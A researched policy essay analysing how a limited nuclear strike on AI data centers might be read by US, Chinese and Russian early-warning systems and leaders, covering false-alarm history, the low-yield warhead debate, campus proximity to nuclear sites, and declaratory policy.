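The United States has the most capable warning system of the three, but it depends on few satellites. MeriTalk counts six in geosynchronous orbit, where they stay above the same part of the Earth, and two sensors aboard classified satellites that pass over the polar regions. By October 2026 the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the previous generation, a 1970s design (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The next generation will have only four satellites, two geosynchronous and two polar (Breaking Defense, 2025). Its first launch slipped from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest.

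The Space Force accepts the smaller number because it plans to put many cheaper satellites in lower orbits, at least 300 to 500 according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. These should be able to follow missiles as well as detect launches, which might give a president a predicted impact area before the radars could. The Pentagon had ordered 101 of these tracking satellites by July 2025 and ordered 72 more that December. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that each should last only five years and that auditors found no reliable estimate of the program's full cost. For now, an American president facing a strike on four campuses would rely mainly on the high satellites and the ground radars.

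China has more recently built a similar combination of satellites and radars. The Department of Defense reports that China probably added two infrared satellites in 2024 and early 2025. It also reports that China has several large radars that can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away, and probably uses them to check the satellites' alerts. China is probably also working toward what the report calls an early warning counterstrike, in which China would launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. In December 2024 its rocket force fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training center, as such a counterstrike would require. The force has probably also loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for that purpose.

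The American and Chinese systems may differ most in how they guard against error. Richter and Tom describe an American rule called dual phenomenology, under which two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar, must confirm an incoming missile before the United States launches in reply. China now has both kinds of sensor, but they judge that it probably lacks the rule. They cannot be sure, because China keeps these procedures secret, and they rely mostly on Chinese military writing, much of which is about speed. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI found that the Chinese researchers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms.

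Chinese researchers are also trying to merge data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into a single assessment. A merged assessment can be more accurate than one from any single sensor, and the system keeps working if one sensor fails. But merging can hide that all the evidence came from one satellite. An officer shown "four missiles, high confidence" might not know that the radars had detected nothing. Shanahan, a retired American general, describes a similar danger for every nuclear state, because people under time pressure tend to trust machines too much and leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. Some Chinese writers are also concerned about false alarms. In 2021, one writing in a military newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

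Russia's early-warning system has many radars but few satellites. *Early warning*, a status page on the system, lists working radars at 11 sites, including Armavir, which Ukrainian drones struck in May 2024. It also lists four warning satellites that may have been working in January 2026, and says reliable detection would probably take ten. Outsiders cannot be sure that all four work. In December 2025 the analyst Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one seemed to be operational, and soon afterwards he wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". If the satellites failed, Russian leaders would first learn of an attack from radar and would lose roughly half the warning time.

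### The dispute over low-yield warheads

In 2018 the Trump administration proposed putting low-yield warheads on some submarine missiles, mainly so that it could answer a limited Russian nuclear attack without using much larger weapons. Critics and defenders argued about how an enemy would interpret a single incoming missile, and much of that debate applies to an attack on AI facilities.

Narang argued that before the new warhead, a Trident launch could only mean all-out nuclear war. With it, one missile might deliver 20 kilotons, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, or as much as 3.6 megatons from eight large warheads. The enemy could not tell which was coming, and because a wrong guess might kill millions of its people or destroy its whole nuclear force, it would have to assume the worst. A government that doubted its own sensors might also take one detected missile as a sign of many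 undetected ones, and launch everything it had before losing it. Narang thought this was certainly a danger with North Korea, might be one with China, and was plausible with Russia.

Long, then at RAND, replied eight days later that Russia had lived with this uncertainty for decades, because Britain already put low-yield warheads on some of its Tridents. Narang's figure of eight warheads per missile was also too high. The New START arms treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and the United States counted 240 deployed Tridents. Eight warheads on each would make 1,920 before counting any other weapon, so Long put the number at five or fewer. Russian inspectors could check the number on a sample of missiles. He added that American policy had long rested on the assumption that Soviet and Russian warning systems could tell a single launch from a large attack. He also argued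 that a Russian government that had just used a few nuclear weapons itself would probably see one Trident as a limited reply.

In 2020, after the Navy had deployed the warhead, the State Department also argued that Russia would have no military need to answer a single missile with a massive attack. Ford (2020), in *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks*, accepts that warning systems cannot measure yield, but says that Russia's could show that only one missile was coming and roughly where it was going. A state launches before impact to use its weapons before the enemy destroys most of them. One missile could not destroy most of Russia's weapons, whatever it carried, because many Russian missiles are on mobile launchers.

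The department also argued that an enemy cannot read the yield of a bomber's weapons either. Perkovich (2020), in *Critiquing the State Department’s Nuclear Posture Clarification*, wrote that this seemed correct but "more like an argument for nuclear disarmament than anything else". The argument about motive was more persuasive. A state that has used nuclear weapons in a limited way is trying to avoid an unlimited war and has no reason to start one over a single missile.

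Moscow's public answer was harsher. The Times of Israel reported that the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia would treat any attack with an American submarine missile as nuclear aggression, "regardless of its weapon specifications". TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported her saying that such an attack would be a basis for a retaliatory strike. This supports Narang on one point, since the ministry refused to promise a milder reply to a smaller warhead. But Zakharova did not say that Russia would fire before the missile landed or that its reply would be massive, and a government has good reason to sound severe when trying to deter an attack.

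The State Department's argument about motive and scale applies well to four warheads on four campuses. According to pimpale, Lieber and Press calculated that a disarming attack on Russia in 2006 would need 2,890 warheads for 799 aimpoints. China has fewer targets, but four warheads would not cover 100 silos. The exception is a decapitation strike, which could use few warheads, so a victim would worry much more about a missile track toward its capital than one toward a desert.

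Long's point about context works against the attacker in the AI case. Long was describing a missile fired during a war in which the other side had already used nuclear weapons, and contrasted it with a single Trident launched out of the blue, which neither Britain nor the United States "would ever contemplate". A preventive strike on AI campuses might also come out of the blue. The inspections that reassured Long have also ended, because New START has expired, and China was never a party to it. A Chinese government tracking four American missiles would have less to go on than Russia had in 2018. It would still know how many missiles were coming, which is the best evidence it could get before impact.

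### What false alarms show about small signals

At least one government has had to interpret a false warning of a nuclear attack by a few missiles, though none has faced a real attack of that kind. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that monitored Soviet warning satellites. The satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and radar had picked up nothing. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, and it later turned out that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

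Petrov could not have launched anything, and several levels of command stood between his bunker and the Soviet leadership. According to pimpale, Soviet planners also generally preferred to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. The incident is therefore weak evidence that one officer saved the world. It is better evidence of how a trained officer reasoned about a small signal, since Petrov took the low number of reported missiles as a sign that the system had failed.

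In 1979 or 1980, depending on the account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the middle of the night reporting that hundreds of missiles were on their way. About a minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether the cause was an exercise tape left in a computer or a faulty chip. The alarm looked like the kind of large attack people expected, so its size gave no reason to doubt it.

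A real strike on four campuses would look much more like Petrov's alarm than Brzezinski's. The victim's officers might suspect a fault for the first 10 or 15 minutes, until radar confirmed the tracks. That delay would do little harm to a state whose forces could survive, and it might prevent a hasty reply. But if the two governments had spent months threatening each other's AI projects, officers might be expecting a handful of missiles. A fault that produced four false tracks would then match the attack they feared, and they could no longer reason, as Petrov did, that such a small attack was probably a false alarm.

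### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the evidence adds up. Suppose the victim's leaders know an attack is under way. Before looking at its details, they think there is a 20% chance it is the start of a disarming attack and an 80% chance it is limited to AI facilities. They then ask how likely each kind of attack would be to produce what their sensors show.

A limited attacker would produce four missiles and nothing else most of the time, say with a chance of 0.9. A disarming attacker would usually fire many more at once, so the chance of seeing only four is 0.2. The chance that the attack is disarming becomes

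(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76

or about 5%. The table repeats the calculation for two other sets of observations, starting from 20% each time.

| What the victim has observed | Chance if the attack is limited | Chance if it is disarming | Resulting chance that it is disarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four missiles in flight | 0.9 | 0.2 | about 5% |
| Four missiles, with tracks toward a missile field | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 14% |
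| Four explosions, with no nuclear forces hit | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 1% |

In the middle row, the disarming attacker's figure stays at about 0.2, on the assumption that such an attacker, firing only four missiles, would nearly always aim at least one at the missile field. The limited attacker's figure drops from 0.9 to 0.3, because that attacker would produce those tracks only if it had chosen a campus close to the field. If no campus were nearby, the 0.3 would fall steeply and the chance of a disarming attack would rise well above 14%. Waiting for impact lowers the chance of a disarming attack to about 1%, because a disarming attacker would very rarely fire four warheads and miss every nuclear target.

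Leaders who were more suspicious at the start would still be more suspicious at the end. If they began at even odds, as a state that had spent a year under threat might well do, the three results would be about 18%, 40% and 5%. The order of the results does not change, and even a suspicious government would learn a great deal by waiting.

Whether it can afford to wait depends on what it would lose. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is disarming. Let *L* be the extra loss from waiting if it is, mainly the nuclear weapons that the victim would never get to use. Let *C* be the cost of launching wrongly, which means starting a nuclear war over an attack that was already finished. Launching before impact makes sense only if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected cost of launching:

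p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *C* / (*L* + *C*).

In these examples, *C* is 9. If most of the victim's weapons would survive a disarming attack, *L* might be only 1, and leaders should launch early only if they are more than 90% sure that the attack is disarming. If *L* is 9, the threshold is 50%. If nearly all their weapons are exposed, *L* might be 81, and the threshold is 10%. The most vulnerable state would then launch at the 14% probability in the middle row of the table, even though the attack had about an 86% chance of being limited. The other two states would not launch at any probability in the table.

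Better sensors change *p*, while survivable forces raise the value of *p* at which a state would launch. A more precise radar might show that a track toward a missile field ended at a campus some distance away, and lower *p* from 14% to 5% or less. That would stop the most vulnerable state from launching. Survivable forces that cut *L* from 81 to 9 would also stop it, by raising the required certainty from 10% to 50%. That threshold would stop the more suspicious government too, since its highest figure was 40%. Submarines at sea also protect a state when its satellites are blind, or when the attacker uses cruise missiles that no satellite can detect.

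The numbers in the table also depend on how differently the two kinds of attacker behave. If a disarming attacker opened with four missiles at four campuses, hoping that the victim would relax, its first move would look exactly like a limited strike, and even perfect sensors could not distinguish the two. But a victim with a secure second-strike force does not need to tell them apart within 30 minutes.

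Warning does help a state protect its forces. pimpale quotes a 1981 Reagan directive saying that the United States must be prepared to launch its bombers on warning, because it could call them back. A government can also send submarines to sea, move mobile missiles out of their garrisons and take its leaders to safety. These steps reduce *L* without starting a war, although an attacker who sees bombers take off and launchers disperse may expect a large reply.

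The United States and China would face different choices. American submarines on patrol keep *L* low, so a president tracking four Chinese missiles would gain little by launching before they landed. According to Pimpale, China keeps its mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where an attacker can find them. Its silos are also in known places. China is working to be able to fire before impact, which suggests that its military thinks it could lose a lot by waiting. An American strike on Chinese campuses is therefore more dangerous while the missiles are in flight than a Chinese strike on American ones, especially in peacetime, before China has dispersed its forces.

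The example only compares a disarming attack with a limited one, so it leaves out the possibility that a limited attacker will strike four more campuses the following week. It also ignores the chance of a false alarm, which would be another reason to wait. The reassuring 1% holds only if the explosions clearly miss the victim's nuclear forces. If a warhead hit a campus but also cut the power to a nearby command post, the victim would be much less certain about what the attacker had meant to destroy.

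## What stands near AI facilities and who uses them

Four explosions that miss every missile silo and command post would be good evidence of a limited attack. Whether a strike on AI facilities can miss them depends on what is near the campuses. What the victim loses also depends on who uses the chips. Nuclear and other functions are entangled when they share sites or systems, so that an attack on one may damage the other or seem aimed at it. An AI campus can become entangled if it is near nuclear forces or command posts, or if its customers use the chips for nuclear functions.

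The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 of the world's largest AI data centers using satellite images and permits. Texas has the most of these (15), followed by Ohio and Virginia (7 each) and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each). *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) places American nuclear weapons at about 24 locations in 11 states and five European countries. Of the five states with the most AI data centers, only Texas and Nebraska have nuclear weapons.

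The table gives rough straight-line distances between published place names.

| AI site | Nearest nuclear or government site of note | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Whiteman bomber base, Missouri | over 600 km |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Barksdale bomber base, Louisiana | over 400 km |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | White House and Pentagon | 40 km |
| Omaha, Nebraska | US Strategic Command headquarters | 25–30 km |
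| Abilene, Texas | Dyess Air Force Base, a planned B-21 bomber base | 10 km |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming (several sites) | F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls 150 nuclear missiles | 2–15 km |
| Amarillo, Texas (under construction) | Pantex nuclear weapons plant | next to the fence |
| Qingyang, Gansu | Yulin silo field | 500 km |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Yulin silo field | 300 km |
| Yiwu County, Xinjiang (planned) | Hami silo field | 200 km |
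| Zhangbei County, Hebei | Beijing | 200 km |
| Hami city, Xinjiang | Hami silo field | 100 km |

### American campuses and their neighbors

Some of the largest American AI campuses are not near any nuclear target. These include Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the most compute, and Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which ranks third. If a warhead were heading for northern Indiana, American officers would have trouble naming a nuclear target it could be meant for.

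The case is less clear-cut for the campus with the second-most compute, which Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene. The B-1 bombers at nearby Dyess no longer carry nuclear weapons, but the Air Force plans to replace them with nuclear-capable B-21s. A strike on Abilene would be harder to interpret once the B-21s arrive.

Omaha may be the most dangerous case. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has its headquarters just south of the city, and an attacker attempting decapitation might well aim there. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's campus in the city has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, and could reach 904,000 by late 2028. As the campus grows, an attacker has more reason to strike Omaha for its AI. The headquarters would probably escape the blast if a warhead of a few hundred kilotons hit the campus,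 but its staff would have to judge the attack while the missile was flying toward their city.

Northern Virginia poses a similar problem. Loudoun County has more than 200 data centers, though many do ordinary cloud computing rather than AI. The blast from a warhead of that size would not reach central Washington, 40 km away, but the wind could carry fallout there and force the government to shelter or leave. Before impact, the president's advisers would see a missile heading for the Washington area and might evacuate the president at once. An attacker that wanted its victim to believe the strike was limited would have good reason to avoid both places.

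A single warhead on a campus near Cheyenne would destroy few, if any, of the 150 missile silos, which are scattered across parts of Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. The launch crews work in buried posts among the silos rather than at Warren Air Force Base. The warhead might still wreck the base. In 2022 a Chinese-linked company started building a cryptocurrency mine about a mile from Warren, beside a Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon, according to The Japan Times (2023). Microsoft warned the government that the mine could be used for spying. A nuclear explosion at that data center would also hit the base, whatever the attacker intended.

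Gizmodo reports that the developers Crusoe and Tallgrass plan a larger project farther from the base, with five data centers 8 miles south of Cheyenne. The first is due to open by the end of 2027. A strike there would probably do only light damage to the base. But until recently a missile heading for Cheyenne would almost certainly have been aimed at the missile wing, and officers might still assume that it was.

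### Weapons plants and government land

Fermi America is building its campus on 5,800 acres just outside the fence of Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear warheads, according to E&E News' *Trump, atoms, AI and the Texas data center gusher*. Fermi signed its first major customer only in August 2026 (Bleeker 2026, *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO*), so for now there is little AI there to attack. Once the campus is running, any nuclear warhead that hit it would also damage Pantex.

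In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Oak Ridge includes the Y-12 plant, which makes uranium parts for warheads, and Savannah River supplies tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's yield.

An attack on any of these plants would look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and politically that might be enough to bring a harsh reply. But the damage would take years to weaken American forces. Every missile already in a silo or submarine could still fly, so a president would have no military reason to launch before the incoming warheads landed. That makes Pantex a less urgent problem than Omaha, even though the AI facility near Pantex is much closer.

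The Air Force also plans to lease unused land at selected bases for AI data centers, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The bases it offered in October 2025, such as Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia, do not store nuclear weapons. A strike on a data center at one of these bases would be an attack on a military base, but not on nuclear forces.

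### China's inland hubs

Since 2020 China has been building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, with the silos in each field roughly 3 km apart. Yulin is the closest field to Horinger, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI campuses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. A strike on Horinger would threaten neither the silos nor Beijing, which is about 400 km away.

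Horinger is part of a larger cluster that extends to the city of Ulanqab, which is even farther from the silos. China Daily reports that Inner Mongolia has about one-seventh of China's computing power, most of it in this cluster. The attacker could therefore hit a substantial part of China's compute without striking near a known missile field.

Farther west, AI facilities and missiles are closer together. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes telecom and cloud companies moving into Hami, where electricity costs about a third of the coastal industrial price. The computing room it describes has only hundreds of servers, so for now an attacker trying to stop Chinese AI would have little reason to strike Hami. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes a much bigger plan for nearby Yiwu County, which would put about 80,500 restricted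 Nvidia chips in one state-owned data center. China may not have been able to get that many chips.

China's nuclear sites also extend beyond the silos. In *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, Torode, Chen and Kawoosa describe more than 80 pads in the Xinjiang desert, connected by roads and conduits to two octagonal bases about 140 and 230 km southwest of the Hami field. The bases are therefore on the far side of the field from Hami city. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar they interviewed, saw a real possibility that the bases help command the Hami missiles. Other scholars cautioned that nobody outside China knows which weapons might use the pads.

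Qingyang, another growing hub, is in the same province as the Yumen silo field, Gansu, but about 1,100 km away from it. China's central storage site for nuclear warheads is closer, in the Qinling mountains a little under 200 km south of Qingyang. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, so in peacetime its leaders might worry more about a missile heading toward the mountains than one heading toward the silos.

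The main inland hub near Beijing is Zhangjiakou, where Alibaba opened a large data center in Zhangbei County in 2016, according to sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. A strike there would give Chinese leaders some reason to fear for the capital, though less than a strike on one of Beijing's chip plants. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has factories in a southeastern district of the city, less than 20 km from the leadership compound. A strike on chip plants as well as data centers would be very hard to tell from a decapitation attempt.

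### Remote places and missile fields

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed building data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. Cheap power and land already draw companies to such places. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, reports that companies plan to build 67% of new American data centers in rural areas. Xinhua cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's remote regions will account for about 70% of the country's new data center orders in 2027. Some work has to stay near users because distance adds too much delay, but companies can train models despite the delay.

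Military planners put missile silos in empty country for some of the same reasons that companies build data centers there. Remote data centers can therefore end up near missile fields, as at Cheyenne and Hami. Montana, where developers plan a 7.2-gigawatt campus, also has a missile field, but the state is large enough for the two to be far apart. Mark Moody, a Cheyenne city council member, pointed out in Blaze Media that the military hid and dispersed the region's missiles, while companies build data centers in tight clusters that make a large target. He also argued that Loudoun County's closeness to Washington helps deter attacks on it. He may be right, but if deterrence failed, that closeness would make it much harder to recognize that a strike was limited.

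AI facilities can be built in remote areas without being close to nuclear forces. The United States has only three missile fields and China three large new ones, and both countries have plenty of empty land elsewhere. New Carlisle and Horinger are both hundreds of kilometers from the nearest silos, though Horinger is only about 40 km from the center of Hohhot, a city of more than three million people. A government could ask developers to stay at least 100 km from missile fields, bomber bases and nuclear command posts, which would prevent nearly all accidental blast damage and make it easier to tell, late in a missile's flight, where it is headed. Mobile missiles are harder to plan for, because once China disperses its launchers in a crisis, one could be parked near any inland campus.

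Distance also affects which weapons an attacker can use. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, China's new silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. AI campuses built equally deep inland would be too, leaving an attacker determined to destroy them with fewer non-nuclear options.

### Who uses the chips

Commercial data centers already do a great deal of government work. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, covering unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The CIA has bought commercial cloud services since 2013. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, in which the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. Over half of federal agencies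 are adopting AI agents, which act without a person directing each step.

These figures do not show that the chips at any one campus do military work. Companies run much of the government's classified computing in separate data centers, often at undisclosed locations, while campuses like New Carlisle mainly train and run commercial models. But the military also uses commercial models, and a copy running elsewhere would survive the loss of the campus that trained it. The American Security Project recommends keeping important systems in several places, up to hundreds of miles apart, but warns that demand for AI compute exceeds supply, so spare capacity may not exist. After losing four campuses, the government would probably have to take chips from other customers to keep its own systems running.

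No public record shows that American nuclear command or missile warning depends on commercial AI campuses. Governments keep such arrangements secret, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that no link exists. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the extent of AI in nuclear command systems an area of growing uncertainty.

Missile defense is the most plausible link between AI facilities and nuclear warning, because it uses some of the same satellites and radars as nuclear warning. The Washington Times (2026) reports that retired officers worried about proposals to ban new data centers in Colorado, where the military processes missile defense data. One of them, former Strategic Command chief John Hyten, expected data to arrive "in mountains". The planned Golden Dome missile shield, due in 2028, would add much more data. If commercial data centers took on that work,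 a strike on them could weaken the country's missile defenses, which would give it a concrete reason to expect more missiles.

Outsiders know less about China. Xinhua describes a Xinjiang computing center that will process satellite images for pipeline operators and farmers in Central Asia. The same chips could process images for the Chinese military, but the article gives no evidence of this. Even a false suspicion of military use could lead to an attack. Iran cited possible use by the American military when it attacked Amazon's data centers.

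### The entanglement argument and its critics

Scholars developed the entanglement argument to explain how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side intending it. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge considers an American conventional campaign against China. American strikes on submarines, missile sites and command posts, meant to win the conventional war, could also weaken China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably fear that the United States was trying to disarm them, and see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

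James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, studied command and warning systems in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). The satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and help defenses to intercept them. China or Russia might attack those satellites simply to get its conventional missiles through. Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear war:

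- **Misinterpreted warning:** the victim takes an attack on its satellites as preparation for a nuclear attack.
- **Damage-limitation window:** the victim fears it will soon lose the means to limit the damage of a nuclear war, for example by hunting enemy missiles, and acts while it still can.
- **Crisis instability:** the victim fears that it will lose its own nuclear forces, and uses them first.

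The critics think governments would be less easily alarmed. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, argued in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022) that the risk of such escalation is extremely low. Wu expects China's nuclear forces to survive accidental conventional damage, and its leaders to keep at least emergency communications with them. China's command system is highly centralized and prioritizes preventing unauthorized launches. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reviewed Chinese writings and interviewed Chinese experts for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found that Chinese strategists doubt a nuclear war could stay limited but are confident that a conventional war would not become nuclear. They worry that this confidence could make a crisis more dangerous.

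When the attacker uses nuclear weapons, entanglement depends on distance as well as on shared systems. A conventional missile can destroy one building and leave the next one standing, so conventional attacks mostly raise the problem when nuclear and other forces share the same system. A nuclear warhead also damages whatever is nearby, so an attack on either Pantex or the Fermi campus could be an attack on both, even if they share no infrastructure.

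Misinterpreted warning applies only in part to a strike on AI facilities. After four nuclear explosions, the victim would know that the attacker was willing to use nuclear weapons and would be trying to judge whether more were coming. The loss of the campuses would be poor evidence of further strikes unless they supported missile warning or command. The damage-limitation window matters only if the victim relies on the lost compute for missile defense or for finding enemy launchers, and public records do not show that either country does. Crisis instability would be low after a strike on New Carlisle or Horinger and higher after a strike on Omaha.

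Wu's argument applies well to this case, because four warheads on inland campuses would probably do less harm to China's nuclear forces than weeks of conventional bombing. The Chinese views that Cunningham and Fravel describe are less reassuring. Strategists who doubt that a nuclear war can stay limited have good reason to prevent one, but after an American warhead has landed, the same doubt could lead them to expect escalation.

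The two governments would also know different things about the area around a target. An American planner could choose a data center in western China because public records show nothing military within 100 km, without knowing that a buried cable to missile silos runs beside the road. Chinese officers would know about the cable. If the explosion cut it, they would lose contact with some of their missiles during a nuclear attack and could not be sure that the Americans had cut it by accident.

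## What nuclear states say would draw a nuclear reply

Nuclear states announce in general terms when they might use nuclear weapons, in what analysts call declaratory policy. Two kinds of trigger in these policies matter for a strike on four AI campuses. The first is any use of a nuclear weapon against the country. The second is serious damage to a certain kind of facility, whatever weapon causes it. A government whose policy includes the first trigger could answer the four explosions with nuclear weapons without deciding whether its AI project was vital. The second trigger matters more for the sabotage and conventional attacks that might come earlier.

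### American policy on nuclear attack

The latest full statement of American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In it, the Biden administration wrote that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to protect the "vital interests" of the United States or its allies and partners. It defined neither phrase but left little doubt that a nuclear attack would qualify. It wrote that American nuclear forces exist to deter "nuclear employment of any scale" and that any enemy use of a nuclear weapon would fundamentally change a conflict, "regardless of location or yield".

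An attacker might use small warheads and choose remote campuses to show restraint. This might affect how hard the United States hit back, but it would not keep the attack below the threshold for a nuclear reply. Striking data centers instead of missile silos would not either, because US policy on nuclear attack does not distinguish between targets.

The review favors a limited and slow reply. If deterrence failed, the United States would try to end the conflict "at the lowest level of damage possible" on the best terms it could get. The United States also keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it, because its forces can still respond after a first attack. The administration expected a president to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. A president tracking four missiles toward four campuses could therefore wait for them to land without departing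 from policy.

The administration also wanted to keep China from concluding that it could gain an advantage from any nuclear use, "however limited". A Chinese strike on American AI campuses would be an attempt to gain an advantage in AI, and it would succeed if the American reply left China ahead. This makes it harder for a president to do nothing, because accepting the loss would let China benefit from a limited nuclear attack. The policy does not require a nuclear reply, however, and the review discusses combining nuclear and non-nuclear forces.

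Trump administration officials have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* quotes Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, on the need to stop China from believing that it can use its arsenal "to coerce us into accepting a fait accompli". An attacker who destroyed four campuses and then announced that the attack was over would be presenting the United States with a fait accompli. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, which promises that the United States will never "be left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". A threat to strike again if the campuses were rebuilt would be nuclear blackmail.

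The 2022 policy is less clear about AI facilities abroad. Most of the advanced chips in American data centers come from Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States. The policy covers nuclear attacks on partners as well as allies but does not list the partners. A nuclear strike on Taiwanese chip plants could badly damage American AI, but it is much less certain to draw an American nuclear reply than a strike on American soil.

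### Attacks on infrastructure

The first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2018) contains the broadest recent American version of the second trigger. It states that extreme circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure, nuclear forces, or the systems that command those forces or warn of an attack.

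AI data centers and their power supply are infrastructure, and the 2018 wording did not require infrastructure to be connected to nuclear forces. A conventional missile attack that wrecked several campuses could have qualified if the president considered it significant. A destructive cyberattack might have qualified too.

U.S. Department of Defense officials presented the new wording as a clarification of long-standing policy. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, compared it with the 2010 review and called the addition unprecedented. Both could be right, since a government can keep an option open for decades before listing the attacks that might lead to its use.

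In 2022 the Biden administration replaced the list with a reference to a "narrow range" of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, without naming the facilities it had in mind. That wording appears to still apply, since officials said in August 2026 that declaratory policy had not changed. A president could still decide that the loss of several AI campuses fell within the narrow range, but an attacker has less warning of this than it had in 2018.

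The difference could matter before any nuclear strike. Erickson (2025), summarizing the Pentagon's latest report on China's military, lists a conventionally armed version of the DF-27 missile, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, among the weapons China has fielded. Fired from northeastern China, it could reach data centers in the Pacific Northwest but not the large campuses in Texas or Tennessee. If China hit a data center with this conventional missile, the case for a nuclear reply would depend heavily on how vital American leaders thought their AI was. If the missile carried a nuclear warhead, the first trigger would apply.

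### The strategy for regional war

The United States uses declaratory policy to tell other countries when it might use nuclear weapons, and secret employment guidance to tell its own planners how to prepare to use them. The second Trump administration is revising the employment guidance through a nuclear strategy review, which it is conducting instead of a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, previewed the results on August 5, 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) cites an NBC News report from the same day that the review would emphasize shorter-range tactical weapons for a regional war with China or Russia. The Pentagon does not plan to publish the review.

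According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Colby wants limited options with a chance of managing escalation and avoiding "an inexorable spiral". After losing four campuses, a president with more small options would be less likely to have to choose between a huge reply and none. But Colby is planning for a regional war with local nuclear use, which he said he feared more than a mass attack on the United States, and a strike on four American campuses is neither. Battlefield weapons based in the western Pacific might not reach AI facilities deep inside China, although the low-yield Trident warhead could.

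The review may also put less weight on damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. If the United States dropped the requirement, Chinese leaders tracking four American missiles would have less reason to expect hundreds more.

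They would have to trust that, however, because they cannot read the review and the American missiles that could disarm them would still exist. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the United States was unlikely to give up damage limitation against either country. He thought the United States was only postponing the problem of being able to limit damage from both at once.

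Kimball and Liang also think that building more tactical weapons signals an intention to use them against enemy forces and "industrial infrastructure". Chinese planners could easily count AI campuses as such infrastructure.

### Russia's conditions

President Putin approved Russia's current policy in November 2024. English versions call it either the Basic Principles or the Fundamentals, as the Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024) explains. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that would permit nuclear use:

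- reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies
- the use of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russian or allied territory, or against Russian facilities or forces abroad
- an attack on critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces
- a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity
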